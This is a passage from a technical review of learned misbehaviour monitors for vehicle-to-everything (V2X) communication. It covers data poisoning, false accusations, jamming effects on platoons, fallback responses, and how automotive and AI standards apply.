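False reports can corrupt the monitor if its developers train it on them, which is a form of data poisoning. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* warns that vehicles that learn together may give attackers more opportunities. If a carmaker labelled messages as attacks because other cars had reported them, colluders could teach a classifier that a legitimate manoeuvre, such as a sharp turn at a particular junction, is an attack. The monitor would then accuse honest drivers who made that turn, even if the attackers sent no more false reports.

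An anomaly detector's threshold is harder to misuse in this way. Suppose the designer sets it so that 99% of the training data score below it. If attackers supplied half the data and made it unusually regular, the threshold would fall, but the false positive rate for honest cars would only double to 2%. Attackers would need far less data to hide attacks. If just over 1% of the data were false and extremely abnormal, the threshold could rise above nearly every honest score, and many later attacks would stay below it. This calculation leaves out how poisoned data would change the model itself.

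In federated learning, the server gives more weight to vehicles that report more data, so attackers can gain influence by exaggerating how much they have. If one of 1,000 vehicles claims 100 times as much data as each of the others, it gets about 9% of the total weight. A limit on each vehicle's weight would prevent this. Shahriar and colleagues suggest collecting training data only from trusted vehicles that the V2X authority selects. This excludes most attackers, but a small group of vehicles may not encounter the full range of normal traffic.

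### Correcting a wrong accusation

Some false accusations will pass all these checks, so the authority also needs responses that it can reverse. 5GAA describes four ways to suspend a vehicle:

| Method | Effect on the accused vehicle | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new certificates | None until it needs new ones | Start issuing them again |
| Revoke some certificates | Receivers reject those certificates | Issue new ones |
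| Revoke all certificates | Receivers reject all of them | Complicated, because the vehicle needs a new chain of linkage values |
| Withhold activation codes | It can't unlock certificates for the next period | Send the code, at little cost |

Withholding activation codes seems the best choice when the evidence is doubtful, because the authority can quickly correct a mistake. But an attacker can continue until the certificates already unlocked run out. 5GAA also suggests doing nothing about some brief problems, since detection and response can take a week. V2X operators haven't agreed when to use each response, and 5GAA warns in its white paper that inconsistent decisions could seem unfair.

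Human reviewers could consider evidence that a monitor doesn't have, such as the accused car's internal records. Whether this is practical depends on the number of cases. The American design is meant for 300 million vehicles. One accusation a year for every 10,000 vehicles would produce about 80 cases a day, which a modest staff could handle, but one for every 100 would produce more than 8,000 a day.

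Rate limits restrict the damage if someone misuses the authority's powers. Other organisations help the authority link certificates, and Brecht and colleagues recommend that they limit its requests, ask for proof that each is authorised, and keep records for regular audits. But an attacker could use up a fixed allowance with false alarms, leaving none to investigate real attacks. Cars have a similar problem because they can create, store and send only a limited number of reports.

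Mass accusations could also overload the revocation lists. Brecht and colleagues assume that every device can store at least 10,000 entries. If attackers got 30,000 honest cars revoked, devices with little memory might have no room for the entries of some real attackers, unless the authority gave those entries priority.

### Are false alarms less serious than missed attacks?

Some researchers treat missed attacks as more serious than false alarms. Sedar and Kalalas, for example, penalised their detector more for missed attacks. A missed attack can make a driver brake for a car that doesn't exist, while a false alarm often only removes a warning that drivers managed without before V2X.

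The American risk assessment partly supports this view. It concluded that even widespread wrongful revocation poses no direct risk to life, because collisions would be no more likely than without V2X. But it reached the same conclusion about false messages, and it considered only systems that warn the driver without controlling the car. Twardokus and colleagues describe a possible collision at a junction, where one car ignores warnings from another whose certificates have been wrongly revoked. The same collision could have happened without V2X, but the revocation adds a new danger if the driver has come to rely on the warnings.

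Even if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm, false alarms can do more harm in total because there are more of them. When one message in 10,000 is false, a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate flags about ten honest messages for every false one it catches. If the car ignores every flagged message, accepting a false message must be at least ten times as harmful as ignoring an honest one for the monitor to do more good than harm. If an attacker raised the false positive rate to 5%, accepting a false message would have to be more than 500 times as harmful.

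## What happens on the road when the monitor is wrong, and how should the vehicle respond?

A monitor can miss an attack, raise a false alarm, or raise a correct alarm too late. The effect on the road depends on how the car uses the V2X messages it receives. Most V2X functions only warn the driver, so a monitor's mistake usually causes a needless warning or blocks a true one.

When a function controls the car, no driver checks the message before the car acts on it. Cars in a platoon, which follow each other under cooperative adaptive cruise control, drive closer together than is safe without the radio, so losing it is itself dangerous.

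### How long can a platoon wait for an alarm?

Platoon simulations often use a gap of about 5 metres. The table compares this with the distance a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) before its monitor raises an alarm. The last column assumes that the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower, relying on radio alone, keeps its speed, so the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × t² metres in t seconds.

| Detection delay | Distance travelled | Compared with a 5 m gap | Gap lost |
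|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.6 times | 0.03 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 6 times | 3 m |
| 8 s | 240 m | 48 times | All of it, after 1.3 s |

The distance travelled overstates the danger because the car ahead is moving too, but a one-second delay is still too long. After one second, the follower is 2 metres behind the car ahead and closing at 6 m/s. To avoid a collision it would have to brake at 15 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's tyres allow. A follower that can brake at 8 m/s² has to start braking within about 0.65 seconds. A detector that needs eight seconds of data, as CITADEL does, can't prevent this collision.

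### What jamming does to a platoon

*A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications* (Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson, 2025) simulated a jammer that fills the whole channel with noise. Four cars using 802.11p drove at up to 100 km/h, gently speeding up and slowing down every five seconds. Each of four published controllers went through 3,575 runs, one for each combination of 13 attack start times, 11 durations and 25 noise levels. A run counted as severe if cars collided or any car braked harder than 5 m/s².

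| Controller | How it sets the gap | Runs with a collision | Runs with hard braking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Fixed distance | 1,475 (41.3%) | 0 |
| Flatbed | Fixed distance | 1,238 (34.6%) | 526 (14.7%) |
| Ploeg | Grows with speed | 0 | 9 (0.3%) |
| Consensus | Grows with speed | 0 | 0 |

P1 did worst when jamming began while the platoon was accelerating, because a car that stops receiving messages keeps following the last command. By a rough calculation, a car stuck on that command would close a 5-metre gap in three to four seconds. This fits the finding that attacks longer than about four seconds caused few additional collisions.

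P1 has a radar, but barely uses it to avoid a crash. Its formula for acceleration has five terms, four of which need received data. The fifth is −ωₙ²ε, where ε is the shortfall in the gap and ωₙ sets how strongly the controller reacts. At the default ωₙ of 0.2, this term adds only 0.2 m/s² of braking even when the entire 5-metre gap has closed.

Ploeg and Consensus rely more on onboard sensors, and Ploeg can switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control when messages stop. Their larger gaps probably also helped. The set-up lists a 5-metre gap for every controller, but a controller that keeps even half a second of headway would leave 14 metres at 100 km/h. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that Consensus needs more space, so fewer cars fit on the road.

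*On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (Malik, 2026) describes a version of P1 that switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control if the latest message is more than 100 milliseconds old. This simple timer prevented the collisions without a learned monitor. Another version kept its own controller but used radar and widened the gaps. It eliminated collisions at some noise levels and cut them by up to 66% at higher ones. But the platoon never braked harder than about 1.5 m/s² in normal driving, so these runs don't show what would happen if the leader made an emergency stop just after the switch.

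The timer is also very sensitive. If a link loses 1% of its messages at random, a car that receives ten a second would fall back about every ten seconds. Waiting for three losses in a row would reduce this to about once in 28 hours and still take only 0.3 seconds. Real losses come in bursts, so false fallbacks would happen more often than once in 28 hours.

### What false messages do to traffic

A timer can't detect a false message, because it still arrives on time. To measure the effect of false messages, a simulation has to let cars react and then send new messages about their changed movement. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, from November 2026, describes a framework that does this with 76 types of attack in nine groups. Its test simulated one hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. 150 honest vehicles adjusted their speed in response to messages.

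There were 66 collisions without an attack. False speeds and related motion data raised the total to 105. The other nine attack cases, including one that combined all the attacks, had between 60 and 76. Each case ran only once, with the same random seed, so differences of ten or fewer may be due to chance. The increase of 39 is probably real, although only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on an attacked message at the time.

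In one of the recorded crashes, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind had almost stopped, but it accelerated in response and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. A basic check for implausible speeds would have rejected the message, and radar would have shown that the car ahead was stationary. The framework has no misbehaviour detector yet, and it switched off the simulator's own safe-speed check while a car was following these commands. The collision counts therefore show what false messages can do to a car that acts on them without any checks. A real car with automatic emergency braking should do better.

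False data can also affect cars that never act on it directly. In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car behind began to move. That car then reported its own movement, and a third car accelerated in response. The second car's report was true, so there would have been no reason for a monitor in the third car to reject it.

Counting collisions alone can hide such effects. With all nine groups of attacks combined, there were again 66 collisions, but encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds rose from 794 to 859. The framework calculates these times from the cars' real movements, which avoids the problem that makes the seven-second increase reported by Park, Park and Jeon doubtful.

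### Missing and out-of-date warnings

Jamming can also block a warning when the driver needs it most. *Evaluation of Jamming Attacks on NR-V2X Systems* (2025) covers two warning functions on 5G radio, one for overtaking and one for turning at a junction, but not platoons. Each simulation had three cars and a jammer some tens of metres away, which sent bursts every 100 milliseconds for eight seconds as the cars came close. Jammers of 1 and 30 watts per band both pushed the signal below the level of noise and interference for much of that time, and the stronger one caused more message loss.

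Two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s each close 480 metres in eight seconds, most of the 600-metre range of LTE-V2X. With the radio jammed, a driver about to overtake would get no warning and might assume that no car was coming. A jamming alarm would be useful even if it came after a second or two, because the car could alert the driver that the overtaking warning wasn't working. A false alarm would do little harm.

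The study's simulations measured the radio link and the distances between cars, but not how drivers would react. The message-loss rate stayed high after the jamming ended, which the paper treats as a sign of fragility. But the rate appears to be cumulative, so it would fall slowly even if every new message arrived.

In the laboratory part, a jammer increased the error in the received signal about tenfold and made a short text message unreadable. All the equipment was stationary, and the horn antennas were a type made for roughly 26 to 40 GHz, far above the V2X band. The experiment confirms that interference can destroy a simple radio signal, but it provides little evidence of how jamming would affect a sidelink radio in traffic.

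Jamming is not the only way to make a car's information out of date. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X-Enabled Road Safety*, from March 2026, examines an attacker who reserves so many sidelink slots that honest cars struggle to find one. It measures the age of information:

age = current time − time when the sender created the latest message received

If a car sends ten messages a second and each arrives instantly, the age of the latest message received from it rises from zero to 100 milliseconds and then drops back to zero. One lost message lets the age reach 200 milliseconds. The usual delivery ratio counts only messages that cars manage to send, so it can look normal while some cars send nothing.

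The simulation had a three-lane motorway with 100 vehicles per kilometre. When the attacker took 90% of the usable slots, 84.68% of messages met the 100-millisecond age limit for forward-collision warnings, against a target of 99.99%. For lane-change warnings, which allow 400 milliseconds, the figure was 86.06%. Most messages that missed the 100-millisecond limit must therefore have missed the 400-millisecond limit too. A car could compensate for short delays by predicting its neighbours' movements, but this attack seems to cause long silences.

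These percentages call for caution because the paper compares them with the targets, not with the same traffic without an attacker. They also don't fit the paper's own formula, which gives an average message age of about 150 milliseconds on arrival even without an attack, so they must use a different measure of age.

The age of a neighbour's last message is useful for a car to track. If the neighbour has been braking at 6 m/s² since it sent a message 400 milliseconds ago, a prediction based on constant speed is wrong by about half a metre in position and 2.4 m/s in speed. In a platoon, the speed error matters more than the position error.

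### What to do after an alarm

A car can respond to an alarm in several ways, which differ mainly in what they cost if the alarm is false.

| Response | Useful against | Cost after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the sender | False messages | The car ignores true warnings from that sender |
| Widen the gaps | Jamming and out-of-date data | The road carries fewer cars |
| Fall back to onboard sensors | Jamming and false messages | The car can't detect hidden or distant hazards |
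| Change slot or channel | Jamming of one slot or channel | Some messages may collide or reach nobody |
| Slow down or stop | Loss of data that the car needs | Journeys take longer, and a car behind may hit it |

Discarding an honest sender's messages can cause a collision if no other car can give the same warning. *LAST-V2X* (2026) simulated three cars in a line, where the first braked hard and the second blocked the third car's view. If the second car passed on the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the first, and there were no collisions in ten runs. Without the relayed message, it waited 3.52 seconds for visual evidence, and seven runs ended in a collision. The test didn't include a monitor, but wrongly discarding the second car's message would have the same effect.

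When a platoon of four cars widens its gaps from 5 to 30 metres, the last car has to drop back 75 metres. If it drives 3 m/s slower than the leader, this takes 25 seconds, so the platoon needs another form of protection in the meantime. In a lane full of platoons, the wider gaps would also cut capacity by about 70%.

Falling back to onboard sensors works immediately but shortens the car's view. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) gives a range of 150–200 metres for the sensors alone and considers objects up to 450–500 metres away when V2X is added. At 30 m/s, a stationary hazard 200 metres ahead is less than seven seconds away. But inaccurate satellite positions in V2X data created ghost vehicles in that study, about four on average when sensor noise was high, so dropping poor V2X data can sometimes give the car a more accurate picture.

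With ordinary adaptive cruise control, each car in a line may also brake harder than the one in front when headways are short, as *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) warns. A fallback should therefore widen the gaps between cars as well as change its data source. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) proposes a simple backup controller that runs alongside the normal one and uses only laser measurements of distance.

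A car can change slot with little disruption because it does so regularly anyway. This helps against selective jamming, which Twardokus and Rahbari link to longer journeys and possible crashes, but not against noise across the whole channel. Changing channel could help against such noise, but only if the neighbouring cars change too.

The most drastic response is emergency braking. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) let a single alarm trigger it. Their attack falsifies the car's own speed reading and doesn't involve V2X. They prove that braking can help preserve collision avoidance if the detector is accurate and fast enough. A detector that made one decision a second with a 0.1% false positive rate would cause an emergency stop about every 17 minutes. Such a stop could put the car behind in more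 danger than the attack would have.

Braking in stages gives the link a chance to recover before the vehicle stops completely. Malik tested a remotely driven vehicle that brakes when the communication delay exceeds 150 milliseconds and releases the brakes if the link recovers. If it receives nothing for 1.5 seconds, it stops and disconnects. In 1,680 simulated delay tests, 31% ended with temporary braking and 45% with a disconnection. A remotely driven vehicle has few other options because it has no driver on board, but a car with a driver or working sensors can usually respond more gently.

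Even a successful defence can slow traffic. In *SafeCoop* (2025), a defence for cars that drive collaboratively restored much of the performance lost to attacks, but journeys took longer, probably because the cars drove more cautiously. A car should therefore require stronger evidence to brake hard than to change its radio slot.

### Protection that needs no alarm

Some protections run all the time, so they are already active when an attack starts. One-shot scheduling for the sidelink, for example, adds a second counter to the one that sets how long a car keeps its reserved slot. When the second counter reaches zero, the car sends one message in a newly chosen slot, then returns to its reserved one. If the second counter starts between 2 and 6, a jammer that follows the reservation can block only about six messages in a row before one goes out in another slot.

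In *Interleaved One-Shot SPS Performance under Smart DoS Attacks in C-V2X Networks*, Sun and Berry (2024) simulated five attackers that aimed at slots used by a single car. They looked at the length that only one in 100,000 gaps between messages exceeds. A pair of cars exchanging ten messages a second would have a gap longer than this about once every three hours. With five target cars, the attack roughly doubled this length to about 12 seconds. One-shot scheduling with the shorter counter cut it to less than 1.2 seconds.

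Averages can also mislead because they don't show how losses are spread over time. The attack cut message delivery by nearly half, yet about 94% of the gaps between received messages were still the normal 100 milliseconds. The lost messages were concentrated in a few long silences, which must have averaged nearly two seconds.

The method can reduce delivery in dense traffic, because a newly chosen slot may collide with another car's. With 70 target cars, the shorter counter reduced delivery by 3.5% and made the normal 100-millisecond gaps between messages about 20% less common. A counter between 5 and 15 raised delivery by 3.3% but shortened the longest gaps less. Sun and Berry assumed that every car could hear every other and that only collisions caused losses. Even their best result leaves an occasional silence of about a second, which is too long for a platoon with 5-metre gaps between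 vehicles and no fallback.

Another approach is to filter out the jammer. The November 2026 design in *Vehicle Speed-Aware Jammer-Resilient Receiver for Multi-User MIMO V2X Systems* uses the Doppler shift to separate a stationary jammer from moving vehicles:

1. The receiver collects a series of signal samples and splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. It sets to zero all frequencies close to zero shift, where it expects to find the stationary jammer.
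3. It converts the rest back into a signal and separates the vehicles using its antennas.

In simulation, a base station with 32 antennas received signals from six vehicles while a jammer's signal was 1,000 times stronger than the average vehicle's. A filter that doesn't require the jammer's location greatly increased the amount of data the vehicles could send, and it worked better at higher speeds.

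The same filter would not work unchanged in a moving car. It would remove messages from a platoon leader driving at the same speed, because they have no Doppler shift, and keep the signal from a parked jammer, which does have one. The car could correct for its own speed, but it would still have trouble measuring the shift. At 5.9 GHz, a relative speed of 30 m/s produces a shift of 590 Hz, but a sidelink message lasts one millisecond, which is only long enough to separate frequencies about 1,000 Hz apart. The method also assumes that the jammer's own signal changes slowly, whereas wideband noise fills every frequency even if its source stands still.

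### Is the learned monitor still critical?

A jammed platoon should rely mainly on a timer for protection, rather than on the learned monitor. The timer can detect missing messages in a fraction of a second, and the car can drop back without first identifying the cause. The monitor can then help decide when the platoon may close up again. A jammer that switched on and off every 20 seconds could make the cars separate and regroup repeatedly, but a monitor that recognised the pattern could keep them apart until the jamming ended. If the monitor were wrong, the cars would only keep wider gaps for longer than necessary.

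The effect of a false message depends on what the car can check with its own sensors. Radar can prevent the car from accelerating towards a stationary vehicle, whatever that vehicle reports, but it can't confirm what a platoon leader two cars ahead is doing or whether a car round a bend has braked. In those cases the car still depends on the monitor. None of the collision experiments described here included a monitor, so how often its mistakes would cause crashes remains unmeasured.

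A car can reduce this dependence by responding gently until it has confirmation. Suppose it receives an unconfirmed braking warning at 30 m/s and slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds. Its speed falls to 26 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance at 6 m/s² from 75 to 56 metres. If the warning was false, the car has lost only 4 m/s.

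## What do safety and security standards require of such a monitor?

A carmaker that installs a learned V2X monitor has to satisfy several general standards and regulations, although no published one deals specifically with such monitors. Suppose the monitor supports cooperative adaptive cruise control by checking the radio link and the messages from the car ahead. When it raises an alarm, the car widens its gap and relies on radar. On recorded attacks, the monitor had 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. An attacker then buys the same model of car, extracts the monitor and designs a jamming signal that the monitor classes as normal.

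A carmaker must meet regulations to sell a car. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but carmakers follow the main ones because authorities and courts treat them as a measure of good practice. None of the documents covered here sets a minimum recall, a maximum false positive rate or a maximum evasion rate for a learned detector.

### UN Regulation 155

The most directly relevant law is *UN Regulation No. 155* (R155), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2025). Its current text includes amendments in force since 10 January 2025. The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type.

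The manufacturer must consider every threat in an annex to the regulation. Several concern V2X, and the annex pairs each with a mitigation.

| Threat in the annex | Mitigation in the annex | Effect on the attacks described here |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed V2X or satellite messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Stops outsiders' V2X messages, but not an insider's |
| Sybil attack | Store cryptographic keys securely | Makes keys harder to steal, but may not stop a car from using all its own certificates at once |
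| Malicious V2X messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Doesn't stop an insider |
| Blocked messages between vehicles | Detect and recover from denial of service | A jamming monitor could provide the detection |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems | Security controls for systems with remote access | Little effect on radio noise |

If a listed mitigation is insufficient for a risk that the manufacturer has identified, the manufacturer must add another appropriate one. For example, authenticity checks are insufficient against insiders. This requirement is the strongest legal reason to install a misbehaviour monitor, although a manufacturer could also meet it with fixed rules or a radar check. The annex's entry on falsified driving data suggests comparing data from different sources.

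The regulation covers jamming less clearly. The word doesn't appear in the annex, but a jammer blocks messages between vehicles, and the regulation requires measures to detect and recover from such blocking. The example car therefore needs some form of detection if its risk assessment finds jamming relevant. A timer that detects missing messages might be enough.

A requirement to verify messages is hard to apply to satellite spoofing, because many receivers can't authenticate satellite signals. In *UN R155* (2023), a submission to the UN working party, the engineering body SAE International accepted that cryptographic authentication could be a good defence, but objected to naming it as an example before carmakers had deployed it widely. An amendment that revised the examples of spoofing took effect in January 2024, after all 35 parties present voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023),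 a website that tracks vehicle rules. The annex still groups satellite and V2X messages together. Even with authentication, an attacker could record genuine satellite signals and rebroadcast them late, so a monitor would still be useful.

### What evidence does R155 accept?

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's risk assessment, design documents and test results, then tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on high risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing" of whether the measures work. An authority could reasonably decide that a benchmark score for recorded attacks is insufficient, since it doesn't show how the monitor performs against an attacker who knows about the monitor. However, the regulation doesn't define sufficient testing, so another authority might accept the score.

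Authorities must use a secure database to tell each other which minimum performance levels they have adopted. An authority could therefore set an evasion limit for monitors without the figure appearing in the regulation or becoming public. The procedure also lets authorities question each other's criteria and agree on a common interpretation.

After approval, the manufacturer must report new attacks and confirm that its mitigations still work at least once a year. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the approval documents. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require further tests. Retraining the monitor could easily count as such a change, which would make frequent updates through federated learning awkward.

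UNECE also requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attacks. Logs of alarms, radio conditions and sensor readings could help clear a car that other vehicles have wrongly reported as misbehaving. The regulation doesn't specify that the data must include these, so a carmaker could comply without recording what the monitor based its decision on.

GlobalAutoRegs lists a British proposal from April 2026 to revise the annex's entries on spoofing, Sybil attacks and denial of service. The proposal is meant to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, and its published summary mentions no performance test for detectors. Another British proposal would let manufacturers obtain approval for individual electronic units. If adopted, it might let a supplier have a V2X unit assessed before a carmaker installs it.

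### How the ISO standards divide the causes of danger

Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different reasons why the example car might behave dangerously.

| Document | Edition | Cause of danger | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Deliberate attack | Threat analysis and security tests |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Malfunction of electronics or software | Hazard analysis, reviews, fault tests and hardware failure rates |
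| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Analysis of driving situations, simulation and road tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors of AI components | Records of training data, model tests and a written safety argument |

R155 mentions ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as examples of what an assessor should know. Following them isn't a legal condition of approval, but ISO/SAE 21434 is the usual way to prepare for approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 correspond closely.

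### Rating an attack under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. For the example car, it would work roughly like this:

1. Identify what needs protection and what happens if it fails. Here, the car needs timely messages from the car ahead, and losing them could cause a collision.
2. Rate the harm, from negligible to severe. A motorway collision would be severe.
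3. Work out how an attacker could cause it. One path is to extract the monitor, design a signal that evades it, and follow the platoon with a transmitter.
4. Rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high. One suggested method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs.
5. Combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

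The first step, deciding which security properties the data needs, can determine whether jamming counts as a threat. In *Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues analysed a general self-driving system for a French research project. They require V2X data to be available, authentic and unaltered if the car uses it to plan and control its movements. They drop the availability requirement, the one that covers jamming, for data that only informs, including ordinary safety messages. A carmaker that copied this classification would overlook the threat of jamming if it later connected the same messages to the cruise control.

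The feasibility of attacking a learned monitor is hard to rate because it can change suddenly. Extracting the model and designing a signal might take specialists months, which suggests a low rating. But if they publish the signal and it works on every car with that monitor, other attackers need only a suitable transmitter. Attackers may also need less knowledge than analysts assume, since ud din and Ahmed's gradual attack on a simulated car's internal network needed no model of the car or its detectors.

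Under the standard, the manufacturer compiles a cybersecurity case from evidence that includes the analysis, the resulting security requirements and test reports. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, is one accepted method. The standard doesn't specify how many adversarial attacks a tester should try on a model, or what share may succeed.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

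ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken memory chip or a programming mistake. The carmaker rates each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in situations where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The combined ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Hazards below A need only normal quality management.

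If a fault stops the example car from braking in a close platoon, the injuries could be fatal and the driver would have almost no time to react. If the car also spends much of its time in platoons, the hazard gets the highest rating, ASIL D. Lowering severity, exposure or controllability by one class reduces the rating to ASIL C.

The carmaker then needs increasingly strict evidence that the design prevents or controls such faults. For ASIL D hardware, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation. This target applies to components that break, so it does not supply the robustness figure that other documents lack. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks can run on hardware that easily meets the target.

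In the example attack, nothing in the monitor has malfunctioned. The chip calculated correctly, the software ran as written, and the model produced the output that followed from its training. An engineer could call the weakness a design fault if, say, someone had mislabelled the training data, but not if the model was trained well, and well-trained models have weaknesses too.

A carmaker can also avoid giving the monitor the main safety task. If a timer and radar can prevent the collision without the monitor, the ASIL requirement can apply to them and a lower one to the monitor. The carmaker then has to show that the monitor can't interfere with them, for example that it can't cancel the timer's fallback because it classifies the channel as normal.

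### ISO 21448 and insufficient performance

ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers the risk that remains when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for some situation. Many of a learned monitor's ordinary errors fit this description. For example, a tunnel that weakens the signal from the car ahead might cause a false alarm, and interference from a badly placed roadside unit might cause the monitor to miss a failing link.

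The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions. The carmaker looks for them, changes the design or restricts the system's use where they cause unacceptable risk, and tests for conditions nobody anticipated. It can combine simulation, test tracks, road driving and data from cars already sold. The carmaker chooses and justifies its own acceptance criteria. It might allow one unnecessary widening of the gap per 10,000 km, a figure the standard wouldn't supply.

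ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. It covers the danger that arises when a faulty roadside unit transmits a signal that the monitor classes as normal while messages are being lost, but the same signal sent by an attacker falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI components

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI to the two safety standards. ISO publishes a PAS, or publicly available specification, when there is not yet enough agreement or experience for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and the choice of training data to tests and monitoring on the road.

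For the example car, the developers would have to derive requirements for the monitor from a vehicle-level requirement, such as keeping a safe distance when the link fails. They would then check that the training data covered the roads and weather in which drivers use the function. Data from one district of Luxembourg, which much of the research on misbehaviour detection uses, would be hard to justify for a car sold across Europe.

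ISO/PAS 8800 comes closer to addressing the monitor's weaknesses than the older safety standards do, because it includes robustness among the properties that developers may have to demonstrate. But developers set the required level of robustness themselves, and the document has no procedure for estimating what attackers can do. A team could therefore show robustness to sensor noise and changing weather, and leave adversarial signals to its security colleagues.

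### What the V2X standards cover

IEEE 1609.2 (ETSI cites the 2022 edition) defines the format of signed messages and certificates. Each certificate specifies which kinds of message its holder may send, so an ordinary car can't validly request an ambulance's priority at traffic lights. The standard doesn't include a way to check whether a message's contents are true.

The ETSI specification for misbehaviour reports, TS 103 759, applies once a monitor has found something suspicious. It doesn't cover how the car should react or the monitor's own estimate of how certain or serious the problem is. The specification assumes that a car checks its outgoing messages and doesn't send any that it would class as misbehaviour. A car whose satellite signals are being spoofed could therefore avoid being reported by noticing that they conflict with its own sensors and withholding its messages.

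The specification gives a car no standard way to report a jammer to the misbehaviour authority. It allows only observations that a reporter can attribute to a particular service and its messages, and a jammer sends neither messages nor a certificate. The car's manufacturer could collect the example monitor's jamming alarms separately.

ETSI (2020) gives an overview of detection methods and comments on how well they perform. It offers only "hints on potential minimum requirements", and these concern the security architecture and reporting. Passing the tests in ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) would not show that a car reports the right vehicles, because the reporting service has no accuracy requirement.

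Certificate policies set the rules for organisations that issue certificates. The first European policy appeared in June 2017. ITS International's *First release C-ITS security certificate policy now available* (2017) describes it as covering the legal and technical management of public-key certificates. The European Commission publishes the current version through a dedicated contact point. The 2018 release that ETSI cites requires certificate authorities to monitor their operations and respond to misbehaviour, but has no rules for vehicles' reports.

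The American credential system has a similar division of work. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) is laid out like a certificate policy for that system. It lists a misbehaviour authority among each certificate provider's functions and covers audits, identity checks and revocation requests. These rules can prevent a careless provider from issuing certificates to the wrong devices, but they don't make a learned monitor in a car more accurate.

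### Does any V2X standard require a receiver to detect jamming?

A 2020 student project led by Billy Kihei, *Detecting Primitive Jamming Attacks using Machine Learning in Vehicle-to-Everything Networks*, concluded that no V2X standard required radios to detect or counter jamming. The students showed that two simple kinds of jammer easily disrupted V2X devices in a laboratory. Their classifier, designed to run in the radio chip, identified the type of jamming with 99.84% accuracy.

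Their conclusion about the standards still appears correct. IEEE 1609.2 deals with messages that have arrived, ETSI's reporting specification excludes anonymous radio noise, and the certificate policies don't regulate reception. European congestion control requires ITS-G5 radios to measure how busy the channel is so that they transmit less when it is crowded. A constant jammer can look like crowding, so this rule might cause legitimate cars to send fewer messages during an attack.

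R155, which took effect in 2021 and applies to the whole vehicle, requires manufacturers to detect and recover from denial of service where it is a relevant risk. A car may therefore need a jamming detector for approval even if its V2X radio meets every radio and message standard without one.

### How the EU AI Act treats a monitor in a car

The EU's AI Act is the only law covered here that mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article sets no numerical limit, but a developer who had never tested the example monitor against evasion would find it hard to claim compliance.

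Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars, however. The Act lists products already covered by EU safety laws in two sections, A and B. Vehicles are in Section B, so existing vehicle laws still govern them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, keeps this arrangement. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only three parts of the Act generally apply to high-risk AI in Section B products: the rule for classifying it, a new article on real-world testing, and the final articles, which mostly amend other laws.

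Two of those final articles concern cars. Article 107, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on vehicle type approval. The European Commission's *Article 109* imposes the same duty for rules under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. Both duties fall on the Commission, so carmakers have nothing new to comply with until it writes the requirements into vehicle law. The European Union expects this to happen "in due course" and gives no date.

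High-risk obligations begin in August 2028 for products in Section A, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* makes clear. Some summaries wrongly apply that date to vehicle safety components, including *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* from ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology.

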